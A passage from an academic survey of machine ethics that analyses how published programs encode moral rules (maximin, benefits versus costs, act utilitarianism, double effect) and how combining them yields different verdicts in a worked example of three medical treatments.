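Maximin can also be one consideration among several. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates each road user's collision probability and harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on a person's age or gender. Where possible, the planner first discards paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. It then adds up penalties for total risk, inequality of risk and the greatest possible harm, and subtracts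 an amount for risks that other road users have brought on themselves. Finally, it balances the result against comfort and speed.

The maximin term is the greatest harm H that a path could cause, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues call γ a discount factor and introduce it because the probabilities are usually low, but the discount depends only on the size of H. With γ = 2, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.25, while a harm of 1 still counts as 1, even if its probability is one in a million.

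Suppose one path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a harm of 0.9 to a cyclist, and another has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a harm of 0.5. The expected harms are 0.00009 and 0.05. Used alone, maximin selects the second path despite its far higher expected harm, much as it selects the New York job. The planner's choice depends on its weights. If it gives weight only to total risk and maximin, and γ is 1, the car takes the first path as long as the maximin weight is less than about an eighth of the weight on total risk. Weighting the principles removes the absolute priority that Harsanyi objected to, but requires someone to choose the weights.

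### Maximin as a reward for learning agents

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) use maximin to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. Four agents gather berries on a grid that starts with 12 berries. They can eat the berries or throw them to one another, and an agent whose health reaches zero dies. In one scenario, short agents can see only the berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the other, each agent harvests its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

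An agent's well-being depends on its health and its stock of berries. After each action, a Rawlsian agent looks at the well-being of the worst-off agent. It gives itself a reward of 0.4 if its action raised that minimum, a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but didn't, and nothing otherwise. It adds this to its ordinary rewards, such as the one for eating a berry.

The paper's general definition instead penalises an agent whenever the minimum falls. Every agent's health declines at each step, so the minimum would usually fall unless the worst-off agent had just picked or received a berry, and the others would be penalised even when they could do nothing about it. The version used in the experiment avoids this because it depends on what the agent could have done, so it is comparative, like the coded rule. Unlike the coded rule, it forbids nothing, so an agent can still neglect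 the worst-off if it expects a large enough reward for doing so. A small improvement to the minimum also earns the same 0.4 as a large one.

Woodgate and colleagues ran each simulation 2000 times and compared the Rawlsian agents with ordinary learning agents. Both kinds received rewards for cooperative behaviour, but the Rawlsian agents' other rewards were lower to offset their additional maximin reward. The Rawlsian societies had higher minimum well-being, which this reward trained them to produce, and also higher social welfare and greater fairness. No agents in the comparison were rewarded for raising everyone's total well-being, so the gains may come from rewarding concern for others in general and not from maximin in particular.

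## The rule of benefits versus costs

Cures have no influence on the verdict under the principle of least bad consequence. The principle of benefits versus costs does count them. It adds up the weights of everything an action leads to and forbids the action if the total is below zero. With plainer names than the original, and without some labels, Berreby and colleagues code it as follows:

```
weightCons(A,E,N) :- cons(A,T,E), weight(E,N).
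weightAct(A,N)    :- available(A), number(N),
                     N = #sum[weightCons(A,E,N1)=N1].
impermissible(A)  :- weightAct(A,N), N<0.
```

The first rule finds the weight of each event that follows from the action, the second adds these weights, and the third forbids the action if the total is negative. Under the helpfulness valuation, these rules forbid Alpha, which has a total of −5, and permit Beta (5) and Gamma (20).

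Berreby and colleagues write that an action is permissible only if its good consequences outweigh its bad ones, but their code also permits an action whose consequences have a total weight of exactly zero. When doing nothing has a weight of zero, as it often does, the code permits it, but the principle as worded would forbid it.

Two details of the code can change a verdict. The condition `number(N)` limits totals to a range that the programmer declares. If the range runs from −100 to 100, an action whose weights add up to −150 gets no total, and the program permits it by default. The square brackets after `#sum` make the solver count every consequence, even when two have the same weight. Current versions of the language add up a set instead, so if the programmer lists only the weights, the solver counts equal weights only once. A treatment with two separate groups of 25 cures and one group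 of 30 deaths would then score −5 instead of 20.

### Act utilitarianism and the threshold at zero

Act utilitarianism uses the same totals but compares them with one another:

```
impermissible(A1) :- weightAct(A1,N1), weightAct(A2,N2), N1<N2.
```

Act utilitarianism forbids an action if any other available action has a greater total utility, so it permits only Gamma. The benefits versus costs rule is in effect act utilitarianism with just two options, the action itself and a neutral option, so it doesn't compare a treatment with the doctor's other treatments.

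A threshold at zero therefore does not require agents to do the best they can. The doctor may give Beta while knowing that Gamma's total is 15 higher. But, as with any absolute rule, the program can assess a proposed action without knowing the alternatives. The rule also permits agents to act on other considerations, so a doctor who does not want to use the organs of patients killed by the treatment can choose Beta.

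The sum leaves out what economists call the opportunity cost of giving Beta, which is the lost chance to give Gamma. Counting this loss as a consequence would make the best alternative the baseline, which would turn the rule back into act utilitarianism.

### Satisficing

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a similar departure from maximising in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). In his example, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded at night in a broken-down car and offers them a free cabin. She chooses the first one she finds on her list that is in good repair and large enough, without looking for the best empty cabin. Slote thinks she still acts rightly. Wyner and colleagues trace this kind of consequentialism to the objection that maximising demands too much of people.

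The coded rule is a form of satisficing with a very low standard, because it permits any action that does no net harm. A manager who gave the family one blanket and left them in the car would satisfy it. A programmer could raise the threshold, but a fixed positive threshold forbids doing nothing, even when the agent has no chance to do much good. If the threshold were 10 and the most good someone could do was give a stranger directions, worth 1, no action would be permissible.

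Philip Pettit replied to Slote in the same symposium. He accepted that settling for a good enough option can make sense as a strategy, for example because searching takes time. But if the manager already knows of two empty cabins and one is better, it is hard to see why she should offer the worse one. Ben Bradley went further in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), arguing that satisficing theories let people deliberately make things worse, provided the result is still good enough. The coded rule has this problem. If the doctor deliberately gave a version of Gamma that cured 31 patients instead of 50, the total would be 1 and the rule would permit it.

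A defender could allow the lesser option only when the better one would require a sacrifice from the agent. This would answer Bradley's objection and fit the original complaint about excessive demands. However, the program would have to compare the options, which the threshold was supposed to avoid.

### Bentham's calculus

The idea of adding up good and bad effects goes back to Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Berreby and colleagues quote Bentham's line about the greatest happiness as the motto for act utilitarianism, but one of his definitions, which does not mention alternatives, is closer to benefits versus costs. He wrote that an action conforms to the principle of utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to reduce it.

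Bentham also described how to do the sum. The person making the judgement takes one affected individual, values each pleasure and pain that the act causes them, and finds the balance. After doing the same for everyone else affected, the person combines the balances. Bentham listed seven dimensions to consider, and the 2017 program keeps only some of them:

| Dimension | Meaning | In the 2017 program |
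|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the pleasure or pain is | Only if the programmer builds it into a weight |
| Duration | How long it lasts | No, each event counts once |
| Certainty | How likely it is | No, every simulated consequence is certain |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | No, later events count as much as earlier ones |
| Fecundity | Whether more of the same kind follows | Yes, through the causal chain |
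| Purity | Whether the opposite kind follows | Yes, through the causal chain |
| Extent | How many people it affects | Yes |

Gamma shows how the causal chain accounts for purity. Killing 30 patients leads to 30 cures, so Bentham would have called it an impure harm. Leaving out propinquity is arguably an improvement, because a cure does not seem worth less for coming later. Leaving out duration is more serious, because a cure that lasts a week counts as much as one that lasts for life.

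Bentham did not expect anyone to carry out the whole procedure before every moral judgement. He thought people should keep it in mind, and that the closer they came to following it, the more exact their judgements would be. A program, however, has to complete the sum to return a verdict.

### Cost-benefit analysis and compensation

Governments apply a similar rule to public projects, usually measuring benefits and costs in money. The United States Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed federal flood projects if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. Like the coded rule, this sets the threshold at zero net benefit and does not consider who gains and who loses.

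Many economists doubted that anyone could compare happiness between people, so they needed a justification for adding one person's gains to another's losses. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks offered one in 1939. Under Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Under Hicks's version, it is an improvement if the losers could not profitably pay the winners to give it up. Suppose a dam is worth 10 million to the farmers whose land it irrigates, and the villagers it displaces would need 6 million to be no worse off. The farmers could pay the 6 million and keep 4 million, so the dam passes Kaldor's test.

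The test does not require the farmers to pay anything. If they keep the whole 10 million, the villagers are poorer, even though the farmers could have compensated them. A defender can reply that over many projects most people will win more often than they lose, but this fails when the same people keep losing. A defender can also reply that the government can redistribute income through taxes, but this works only if the government actually does so.

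Measuring benefits by what people would pay also gives more influence to the rich, who can pay more for the same improvement. The coded rule avoids this if the programmer counts everyone equally. It also avoids a flaw that the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in Kaldor's test in 1941. A change can pass the test and then its reversal can pass too, because the change alters how much people have and therefore what they would pay. With fixed weights this can't happen, because reversing a change reverses the sign of its total.

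Compensation makes little sense for Gamma, because nobody can compensate the 30 patients who die. Economists usually account for deaths by asking what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying. That may suit a road safety programme, in which nobody knows who will be saved, but it is little help in estimating what a particular person would accept in return for certain death.

### Who bears the cost

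A treatment that cures 20 patients and kills nobody would have a total of 20, the same as Gamma's, so the coded rule permits both and act utilitarianism treats them as equally good. The total measures only the difference between gains and losses. Bentham's procedure would at least calculate a separate balance for each person before adding them up, whereas the code adds up events that involve whole groups.

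Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. When Gamma kills one patient and cures another, the patient who is killed gets no benefit in return.

A consequentialist can answer that the patients who are cured are separate persons too. Refusing Gamma leaves people ill who would have recovered, and counting everyone equally is a way of taking each person seriously. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the sum ignores individuals, but the transplants raise another difficulty. Gamma passes the rule only because surgeons use the organs of the people it kills, so a doctor who justifies Gamma by the rule relies on those deaths being useful.

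### Enough small benefits

The sum lets small benefits to many people outweigh a death, as the chocolates outweighed a patient's life. Suppose a programmer gives a life a weight of 1,000 and a courtesy a weight of 1. An action that kills one person and brings a courtesy to each of 1,001 others has a total of 1, so the benefits outweigh the cost. The code would permit the killing even with 1,000 courtesies, when the total is zero.

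T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of addition in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes, and the match will last another hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his view, an objection to a principle has to come from an individual, and no single viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's. He lets numbers matter when the harms are comparable, as when someone can save either one life or two.

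Norcross argues the opposite in *Comparing Harms* (1997), that consequentialists should accept that enough headaches are worse than a death. One of his arguments uses a series of harms, each slightly less bad than the one before. One death seems less bad than some large number of slightly smaller harms, each of those seems less bad than some large number of harms slightly smaller still, and so on down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some number of headaches must be worse than the death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject transitivity or find a step at which no number of the smaller harms is worse than one of the larger.

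Norcross also points to speed limits. A lower national limit would save lives, but most people think it permissible to allow faster driving for convenience. Someone who agrees with Scanlon can reply that each driver accepts a small risk in return for a benefit, while Jones gets nothing from the broadcast. That seems a good reply to the speed limit argument, but it does not affect the argument from the series of harms, which involves no risk. A program that gives every harm a finite weight and adds the weights in effect implements Norcross's view.

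### Priority, caps and distributional weights

A programmer who agrees with Scanlon about Jones can change the sum in several ways. One is lexical priority, under which a lesser value counts only when the options are equal on the more important one. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) do something similar by sorting facts into fields. In their test case, a military drone is flying to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can either protect the civilians by putting itself in the missile's path, which lets the launcher survive, or continue its mission.

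Without a ranking of fields, Bonnemains and colleagues' utilitarian test gives no decision. If humans rank above goods, the test requires the drone to protect the civilians. But the size of a harm then no longer matters in comparisons between fields, which they acknowledge could lead to questionable conclusions. For example, a slight injury to one civilian would outrank the loss of the drone, the mission and the factory together.

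Another remedy is to cap how much a lesser value can contribute. If courtesies can add no more than 500 to an action's total, they can never outweigh a life worth 1,000. There is also independent reason to doubt that each additional unit of a good thing adds the same amount. Wyner and colleagues point out that one beer may promote happiness, but eight lead to a hangover.

But a cap makes the verdict depend on how the programmer divides up the agent's conduct. Suppose one action brings 1,000 courtesies and does harm worth −600. With the cap, its total is −100 and the rule forbids it. If the agent splits the action in two, each half brings 500 courtesies and does harm worth −300, so each totals 200 and the rule permits both.

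In cost-benefit analysis, distributional weights take account of who bears the cost, usually by making a given sum of money count for more when it goes to a poorer person. If the villagers' losses count double, the dam's costs rise to 12 million against benefits of 10 million, and the dam fails the rule. This may be too strict, because if the farmers paid the villagers 7 million, the farmers would still gain 3 million and the villagers would gain 1 million. The analyst has to assess the dam and the payment as one project to count these gains.

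The 2017 program can already apply distributional weights, because it can count some groups for more than others. These weights have little use in the treatment case, since all the patients begin with the same disease. The programmer could give double weight to those who die, but the rule would then forbid all three treatments. Distributional weights also do not solve the problem of small benefits. Doubling the victim's weight only raises the number of courtesies needed to outweigh the death to 2,001.

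### Proportionality in the doctrine of double effect

Berreby and colleagues use the same sum a second time, as part of the doctrine of double effect. This doctrine, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, permits someone to cause a serious harm as a side effect of a good act in some cases where it would be wrong to cause it as a means. In Joseph Mangan's formulation of 1949, the act must meet four conditions:

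1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. There is a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

The fourth condition prevents people from excusing a harm merely because it is a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may intend only to relieve the pain, but pain relief is too small a benefit to justify the death.

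Researchers have coded the fourth condition in different ways. The table includes the HERA software of Lindner and colleagues, the work of Bonnemains and colleagues, and a program that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) describe in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

| Program | A harm is proportionate if |
|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues | the weights of all the action's consequences add up to zero or more |
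| Lindner and colleagues | the weights of its direct consequences add up to more than zero |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | its net utility over time exceeds a positive threshold |
| Bonnemains and colleagues | its bad facts stand in the right relation to its good facts, with no adding up |

Under the helpfulness valuation, the 2017 program's version of the doctrine permits only Beta. Alpha fails the fourth condition because its total is negative. Gamma passes the fourth condition but fails the third because the killing leads to the transplant cures.

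The printed code contains a naming error that would have changed this result. The fourth condition uses the name `benefitsCosts` for the principle, but the rule defines it as `benCosts`. Because `benefitsCosts` is never defined, a solver would treat the condition as satisfied and permit Alpha. The published results list Alpha as impermissible, so the program that produced them presumably used matching names. Such errors are easy to miss when actions are permitted by default, because the program still returns an answer.

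In cases of self-defence, the verdict can depend on the exact threshold. Suppose a man kills an attacker to save his own life, with each life worth 1. The total is zero, which counts as proportionate for Berreby and colleagues but not for Lindner and colleagues. Aquinas thought that such a killing could be lawful, but not if the man used more violence than he needed. If the attacker threatened two people, the total for killing him would be 1 even if a shove would have stopped him, so a sum cannot check whether the violence was necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plausible versions of the doctrine require agents to minimise the harm and consider less harmful alternatives, which makes the doctrine partly comparative. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the action to be unavoidable in their informal statement of the doctrine, but leave this condition out of the code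 because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

The Catholic tradition also considers more than the size of the harm. Peter Cataldo lists five dimensions, including how far the bad effect depends on the act, how close the two are, and how certain the effect is. The 2017 program doesn't represent these differences of degree, because it treats an event as either a consequence of the action or not.

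Govindarajulu and Bringsjord come closer to the idea that benefits should exceed harms by a significant amount. For an action at time t, their condition is:

Σ (for y = t+1 to H) [Σ μ(f, y) for facts the action makes true − Σ μ(f, y) for facts it makes false] > γ

Here μ(f, y) is the value of fact f at moment y, H is the last moment considered, and γ is the threshold. In their trolley simulations, each death has a value of −1 at every moment and γ is 0.5. Diverting the trolley kills one person and saves two, so if prevented deaths count as benefits, each moment after the two would have died adds a net value of 1. Pushing someone in front of the trolley also meets this condition, but the program forbids it because that person's death is the means of saving the two.

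This sum keeps Bentham's dimension of duration, but it makes the result depend on the horizon H. A benefit of 0.1 per moment totals 0.5 over five moments and fails, but it passes over six. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that increasing H makes the doctrine stronger. That is true of the ban on using harm as a means, which then has to hold over more moments, but the utility condition can become easier to meet. With a fixed positive threshold, the result also depends on the number of people. If each cure and death is counted once and γ is 10, Beta would fail for 100 patients, with a total of 5, and pass for 300, with a total of 15, although each patient's prospects are the same. A threshold of zero does not have this problem.

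Bonnemains and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. In an earlier paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, they criticised the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues for basing proportionality only on the number of lives saved. They instead ask whether one fact is proportional to another, meaning that its importance is lower than or close to the other's. The programmer enters these judgements. To compare whole sets of facts, they offer two criteria:

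- **Each for one:** every bad fact is proportional to at least one good fact.
- **One for each:** every good fact has at least one bad fact proportional to it.

They illustrate the difference with Sam, who is thinking of stealing a candy. He would feel guilty and be punished, and he considers the guilt, but not the punishment, proportional to having the candy. The theft fails the first criterion because of the punishment, but passes the second because the candy is the only good fact and the guilt is proportional to it. The second criterion therefore ignores the worst effect as long as a milder one is proportional to the good fact, and adding harms can never make a passing action fail.

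The first criterion has the opposite weakness. Under it, one great benefit can justify any number of separate harms, as long as each harm alone is proportional to the benefit. If one death is proportional to saving five people, then ten separate deaths to save the same five also satisfy the criterion.

The choice of criterion decides the drone case. If the drone continues its mission, the bad fact is the harm to the civilians, and the good facts are an undamaged drone, a completed mission and a safe factory. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the harm is proportional to the factory's safety but not to the drone's. Continuing the mission therefore passes the first criterion and fails the second. It fails because of an extra benefit, and would pass if the programmer left out the undamaged drone and the completed mission. Putting the drone in the missile's path is proportionate under both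 criteria, but the doctrine still forbids it because destroying the drone is the means of protecting the civilians.

The philosopher Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine suggests how a program could keep the sum and still take account of means. Quinn thought that harming people by deliberately involving them in a plan is not always wrong, but needs a greater benefit to justify it than causing the same harm indirectly. A programmer could give extra weight only to deaths that serve as means. If these counted double, the rule would forbid Gamma but still permit Beta.

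## Applying the three rules together

Berreby and colleagues remark that theories of the Right can complement one another and sometimes must. Their example is the doctrine of double effect, which they say does not address actions with purely bad effects and would benefit from an added consequentialist principle. But the fourth condition of their own version is already such a principle, the benefits versus costs rule, which by itself forbids every purely detrimental action. Adding a separate ban on purely detrimental actions therefore changes nothing once the programmer corrects the naming error in that condition.

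### Which rules imply which

If every person and every value has a weight above zero, a purely detrimental action has a negative total, because it leads to at least one event with a negative weight and to none with a positive weight. The principle of benefits versus costs then forbids everything that the ban on purely detrimental actions forbids, as well as some actions that the ban permits, such as giving Alpha. If a weight is zero, however, the ban can forbid an action that benefits versus costs permits. For example, if a programmer lists politeness as a value but gives it a weight of zero, an action that is merely rude is still purely detrimental, but its total is zero.

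Act utilitarianism is stricter still when at least one available option has a total of zero or more. Any action with a negative total is then worse than that option, so act utilitarianism forbids everything that the benefits-versus-costs rule forbids. It also forbids Beta, which the benefits-versus-costs rule permits. If every option has a negative total, act utilitarianism is not stricter, because it permits the option with the highest total and the benefits-versus-costs rule forbids them all.

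The principle of least bad consequence does not fit into this chain. It forbids Gamma, which the ban, benefits versus costs and act utilitarianism all permit, and it permits Alpha, which benefits versus costs and act utilitarianism forbid. It can also contradict the ban. In the choice between Delta (99 deaths and one cure) and Epsilon (one headache), the ban permits only Delta, while the principle of least bad consequence permits only Epsilon.

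If the programmer models a neutral option as an event with a weight of zero, the principle of least bad consequence forbids any action that leads to an event with a negative weight. Every action with a negative total leads to at least one such event, so the principle forbids everything that benefits versus costs forbids, and therefore everything that the ban on purely detrimental actions forbids. It can still differ from act utilitarianism, which forbids the neutral option whenever another option does more good than harm.

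### Combined verdicts on the three treatments

No treatment passes all three rules under the helpfulness valuation. The ban on purely detrimental actions permits all three treatments, the principle of the least bad consequence permits only Alpha, and the principle of benefits versus costs permits only Beta and Gamma.

The doctor could instead apply the rules in sequence, using each rule only on the options left by the previous one. Applying benefits versus costs first removes Alpha. The principle of least bad consequence then leaves only Beta, whose worst consequence has a weight of −25, compared with −30 for Gamma. In the reverse order, the principle of least bad consequence leaves only Alpha, which benefits versus costs then removes, so no option remains.

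The order matters because one rule is absolute and the other comparative. The absolute rule judges each action without regard to the alternatives, so applying it last is the same as requiring an action to satisfy both rules. The comparative rule, applied last, compares only the actions that remain, and removing Alpha lowers the standard that Beta has to meet. A rule that picks the best action from a list also leaves at least one, unless the list is empty. A programmer who wants an answer should therefore apply the absolute rules first.

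As printed, the 2017 code instead compares each action with every other action that has a worst consequence, including those that another rule forbids, so Alpha would still count against Beta. The programmer would have to restrict the comparison to actions that have passed the benefits-versus-costs rule.

The choice of Beta is also hard to defend, because the doctor counts cures in the first step but ignores them in the second. If Alpha cured five more patients, its total would rise to 0 and it would pass the first step. The second step would then select Alpha, because it kills the fewest. Improving Alpha would thus make the doctor switch from Beta, with a total of 5, to Alpha, with a total of 0.

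The table shows the results for both valuations, with and without the option of treating nobody, which counts here as an event with a weight of zero.

| Procedure | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, with treating nobody | Right to life | Right to life, with treating nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require all three rules | None | Treating nobody | Alpha | Treating nobody |
| Benefits versus costs, then least bad | Beta | Treating nobody | Alpha | Treating nobody |
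| Least bad, then benefits versus costs | None | Treating nobody | Alpha | Treating nobody |
| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Gamma | Alpha | Alpha |

Under the right to life, the rules agree on Alpha because every treatment has a positive total. The code for that valuation would give treating nobody a weight of 100 instead of zero, like the sugar pill, and act utilitarianism would then choose it too.

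Treating nobody ensures that the program always has an answer, but it also means that nobody is cured. This answer is available only if the program uses the code of benefits versus costs, because treating nobody fails the principle as worded. If the program followed the wording instead, then with the helpfulness valuation, applying benefits versus costs first would again lead to Beta, and the other two combinations would again permit nothing.

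### Requiring, ranking, filtering and weighing

Someone who accepts several rules can require an option to pass all of them, rank the rules, use one to rule out options and another to choose among the rest, or weight each rule by how likely it is to be correct.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, combine the first three methods. They sort principles into ranked classes and use the highest class with a principle that rules something out in the situation. If several principles in that class apply, an option must pass them all. They also mention a more lenient version, in which passing one is enough. If benefits versus costs and least bad consequence have equal rank, neither version helps the doctor much, because the strict version permits none of the three treatments and the lenient version permits all of them.

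After this filter, the agent chooses the remaining option that best serves its ordinary goals. Baum and colleagues illustrate the need for a filter with a hospital robot that has enough charge to resuscitate a patient but not to return to its charging station afterwards. If the robot expects further emergencies, recharging first may have the higher expected utility. They think it should help the patient in front of it, partly because people would not trust a robot that left without helping. A consequentialist could count this loss of trust among the consequences. Baum and colleagues accept that a complete moral agent could do so, but they do not think present systems are such agents.

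Limarga and colleagues use a sequence of values instead of a sequence of rules in their example of a burning building. The robot can evacuate the employees, put out the fire and call the fire department, in various orders. If only the employees' safety counts, utilitarianism permits five plans, all of which begin with the evacuation. The program then compares those five by the damage to the building and keeps the two in which the robot fights the fire immediately after the evacuation. Each step keeps the best of the plans it receives, so the sequence always leaves at least one plan.

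*Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) uses a ranking of principles differently. Its program first records whether each action passes each principle and only then consults the ranking. The paper returns to the case in which a killer asks where someone is hiding, but adds the option of refusing to answer. Telling the truth and refusing both pass the top principle, the paper's version of double effect, while lying fails it. Refusing also passes the next principle, which forbids breaking any moral rule, so the program selects it over telling the truth.

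Suppose the doctor ranks benefits versus costs above least bad consequence in this system. Beta and Gamma both pass the first principle but fail the second because the program has already compared them with Alpha, so they remain tied. Applying the rules in sequence would break the tie in favour of Beta, because the second comparison would leave Alpha out. If the doctor reverses the ranking, Alpha wins despite its negative total.

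Cointe and colleagues also wrote code for an agent called Robin Hood, who can give, steal, court, tax or wait. His top principle requires an action to be possible, desired and moral, and no action passes it. The program then tries the next principle, and only giving to Paul, the one poor agent, passes. The program returns nothing only if every action fails every principle. All three of the doctor's treatments pass the ban, so the doctor will always get an answer, but it may come from a principle that the doctor cares little about.

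Weighing avoids such absolute priority. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes a method that scores each action by a weighted sum of how well it satisfies several duties, then selects the action with the highest score. The weights express how important the duties are, unlike credences, which express how likely someone thinks it is that a moral principle is correct.

A simple way to use credences is to score each treatment by the combined credence of the rules that permit it. Suppose the doctor has a credence of 40% in least bad consequence, 30% in benefits versus costs and 30% in act utilitarianism. Alpha scores 40, Beta 30 and Gamma 60, so the doctor gives Gamma. The ban could not affect this result, because it permits all three treatments.

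This method ignores how much better or worse each rule takes an option to be. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method that uses these amounts when they are comparable across theories. An agent multiplies each theory's rating of an option by the credence in that theory and adds up the results. The doctor would have difficulty making the amounts comparable. Suppose the doctor gives credence only to least bad consequence and act utilitarianism, and uses their weights as they stand (−20 and −30 for Alpha and Gamma under the former, −5 and 20 under the latter). Gamma beats Alpha once the credence in act utilitarianism exceeds about 29%. But least bad consequence needs only a ranking, so multiplying its weights by ten would leave its own verdicts unchanged while raising the required credence in act utilitarianism to 80%.

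### Empty answers and moral dilemmas

Programs differ widely in what they do when they can't satisfy all their principles. Genet, the software in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020), reports the conflict to the user and makes no decision. This leaves the decision to people, who may also disagree. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that collecting the values of the people concerned does not by itself guarantee that such a system is correct.

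In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), an agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. If someone is standing on the bridge, the agent has a reason to wait, and if someone is drowning, it has a reason to rescue them. When it can't do both, it follows the higher-ranked reason. If neither ranks higher, it randomly picks one of the incompatible sets of obligations and follows it. A doctor who used this method with two unranked rules might give Alpha one day and Gamma the next to identical groups of patients.

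A third approach treats the decision as a debate. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, describe a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to alert the parents or the police. Its program gathers arguments from the family, the manufacturer and the law. It looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and can answer every attack from outside, then chooses between them using a ranking of values. At least one such set always exists, as Liao and colleagues point out, but it may be empty. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, no argument can be defended without contradiction, so only the empty set qualifies. In the similar scheme of Boissier and colleagues, the agent does not act if the accepted set contains no argument for a plan.

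An agent can rarely avoid a choice by doing nothing, because inaction has consequences too. If a program forbids both options in the trolley problem and the agent stops there, it has still taken one of them by letting the trolley continue.

Consequentialists have a general reason to regard an empty answer as a fault. If the list of options is finite and "better than" never runs in a circle, someone who starts with any option and keeps moving to a better one must end at an option that nothing beats. If all the options are comparable, that option is at least as good as every other, and act utilitarianism permits it. Without a finite list, there may be no best option, as when someone can always give one more coin from an inexhaustible fund. Without comparability, the search may end at an option that is merely unbeaten, like those that the Pareto principle permits. The doctor's case meets these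 conditions because there are only three treatments, each with a total, and Gamma's total is the highest.

In one case, the code from Limarga and colleagues permits no plan, which is clearly a fault. One of their rules, which they trace to the 2017 program and call hedonism, requires a plan to end with more good than there was at the start. In the burning building, nobody is hurt when the robot begins, so if safety is all that counts, no plan can improve on the start and the rule forbids even evacuating everyone. Comparing the plans with inaction would have shown the evacuation as a benefit.

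Other philosophers think an empty answer can be true. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two obligations conflict, acting on one does not cancel the other, which is why a person may reasonably feel regret even after choosing for the best. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues distinguish a weak sense of "moral dilemma", a conflict between moral requirements, from a strong sense, in which no available action is right. They commit themselves only to the weak sense. A consequentialist can also accept weak dilemmas and explain the regret. A doctor who gives Gamma has good reason to regret 30 deaths, but this does not show that giving Gamma was wrong. To establish a strong dilemma, a defender would need a reason beyond regret to think that the unmet obligation still makes the action wrong.

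Programmers use the word "dilemma" for situations that need different responses. Cointe and colleagues call a choice a dilemma if a principle cannot indicate the best option. That includes a tie between two equally good treatments, where the doctor may pick either. A program should report a tie separately from a case where every option fails.

*Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) defines a dilemma by what the agent can avoid. An agent who must kill either Alice or Bob faces a dilemma, but the dilemma disappears if a third action spares both. The definition also allows for a limit on how much the agent should have to sacrifice. This limit matters for the doctor because treating nobody avoids all the killings but gives up every cure.

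In the treatment case, the empty answer is weak evidence of a strong dilemma. The patients and treatments are the same whichever rule the doctor applies first, yet one order leaves Beta and the other leaves no option. Someone who accepts both rules without exception can reply that applying them in sequence relaxes the second one, since Beta's worst consequence is still worse than Alpha's. That is true, but the empty answer then shows that the two rules conflict, which is useful to whoever chose them, without giving any reason to think that the doctor must do wrong.

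## Plans, uncertain outcomes and the amount of computation

The rules so far apply to a single action with known results. But agents usually have to carry out several actions in a row, and they rarely know exactly what will result.

### Why judging each action separately fails

In the 2017 program, the transplants follow automatically once Gamma has killed 30 patients. If they were instead a separate action that the doctor took a day later, giving Gamma would lead to 30 deaths and 20 cures, a total of −10, and the principle of benefits versus costs would forbid it. The transplants add 30, so the two actions together total 20 and the principle would permit them as a plan. A program that judged each action separately would reject giving Gamma and never reach the transplants. Lindner and colleagues similarly point out that, under utilitarianism, an action that lowers utility for a while may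 be a necessary step towards the best final state.

Judging actions separately can also be too permissive. Suppose a doctor gives a patient one drug on Monday and another on Tuesday, each harmless alone but fatal in combination. A program that looks up the usual effects of each drug permits both. If it instead simulates Tuesday's drug in a patient who has already taken Monday's, it finds the danger, but only after the first dose.

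Harm can also be temporary. A heart surgeon stops a patient's heart, repairs a valve and restarts the heart. A do-no-harm rule applied only to the first action forbids the operation, because stopping the heart would kill the patient if it were never restarted.

### Three tests for a whole plan

Lindner and colleagues judge a plan by the state of the world when it ends. Each fact has a value, and the value of a state is the sum of the values of all the facts that hold in it. A plan is a sequence of the agent's actions that reaches the agent's goal. Other events, such as the movement of a trolley, happen at fixed times. Their main tests are:

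- Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible if no reachable state has a higher value than the plan's final state.
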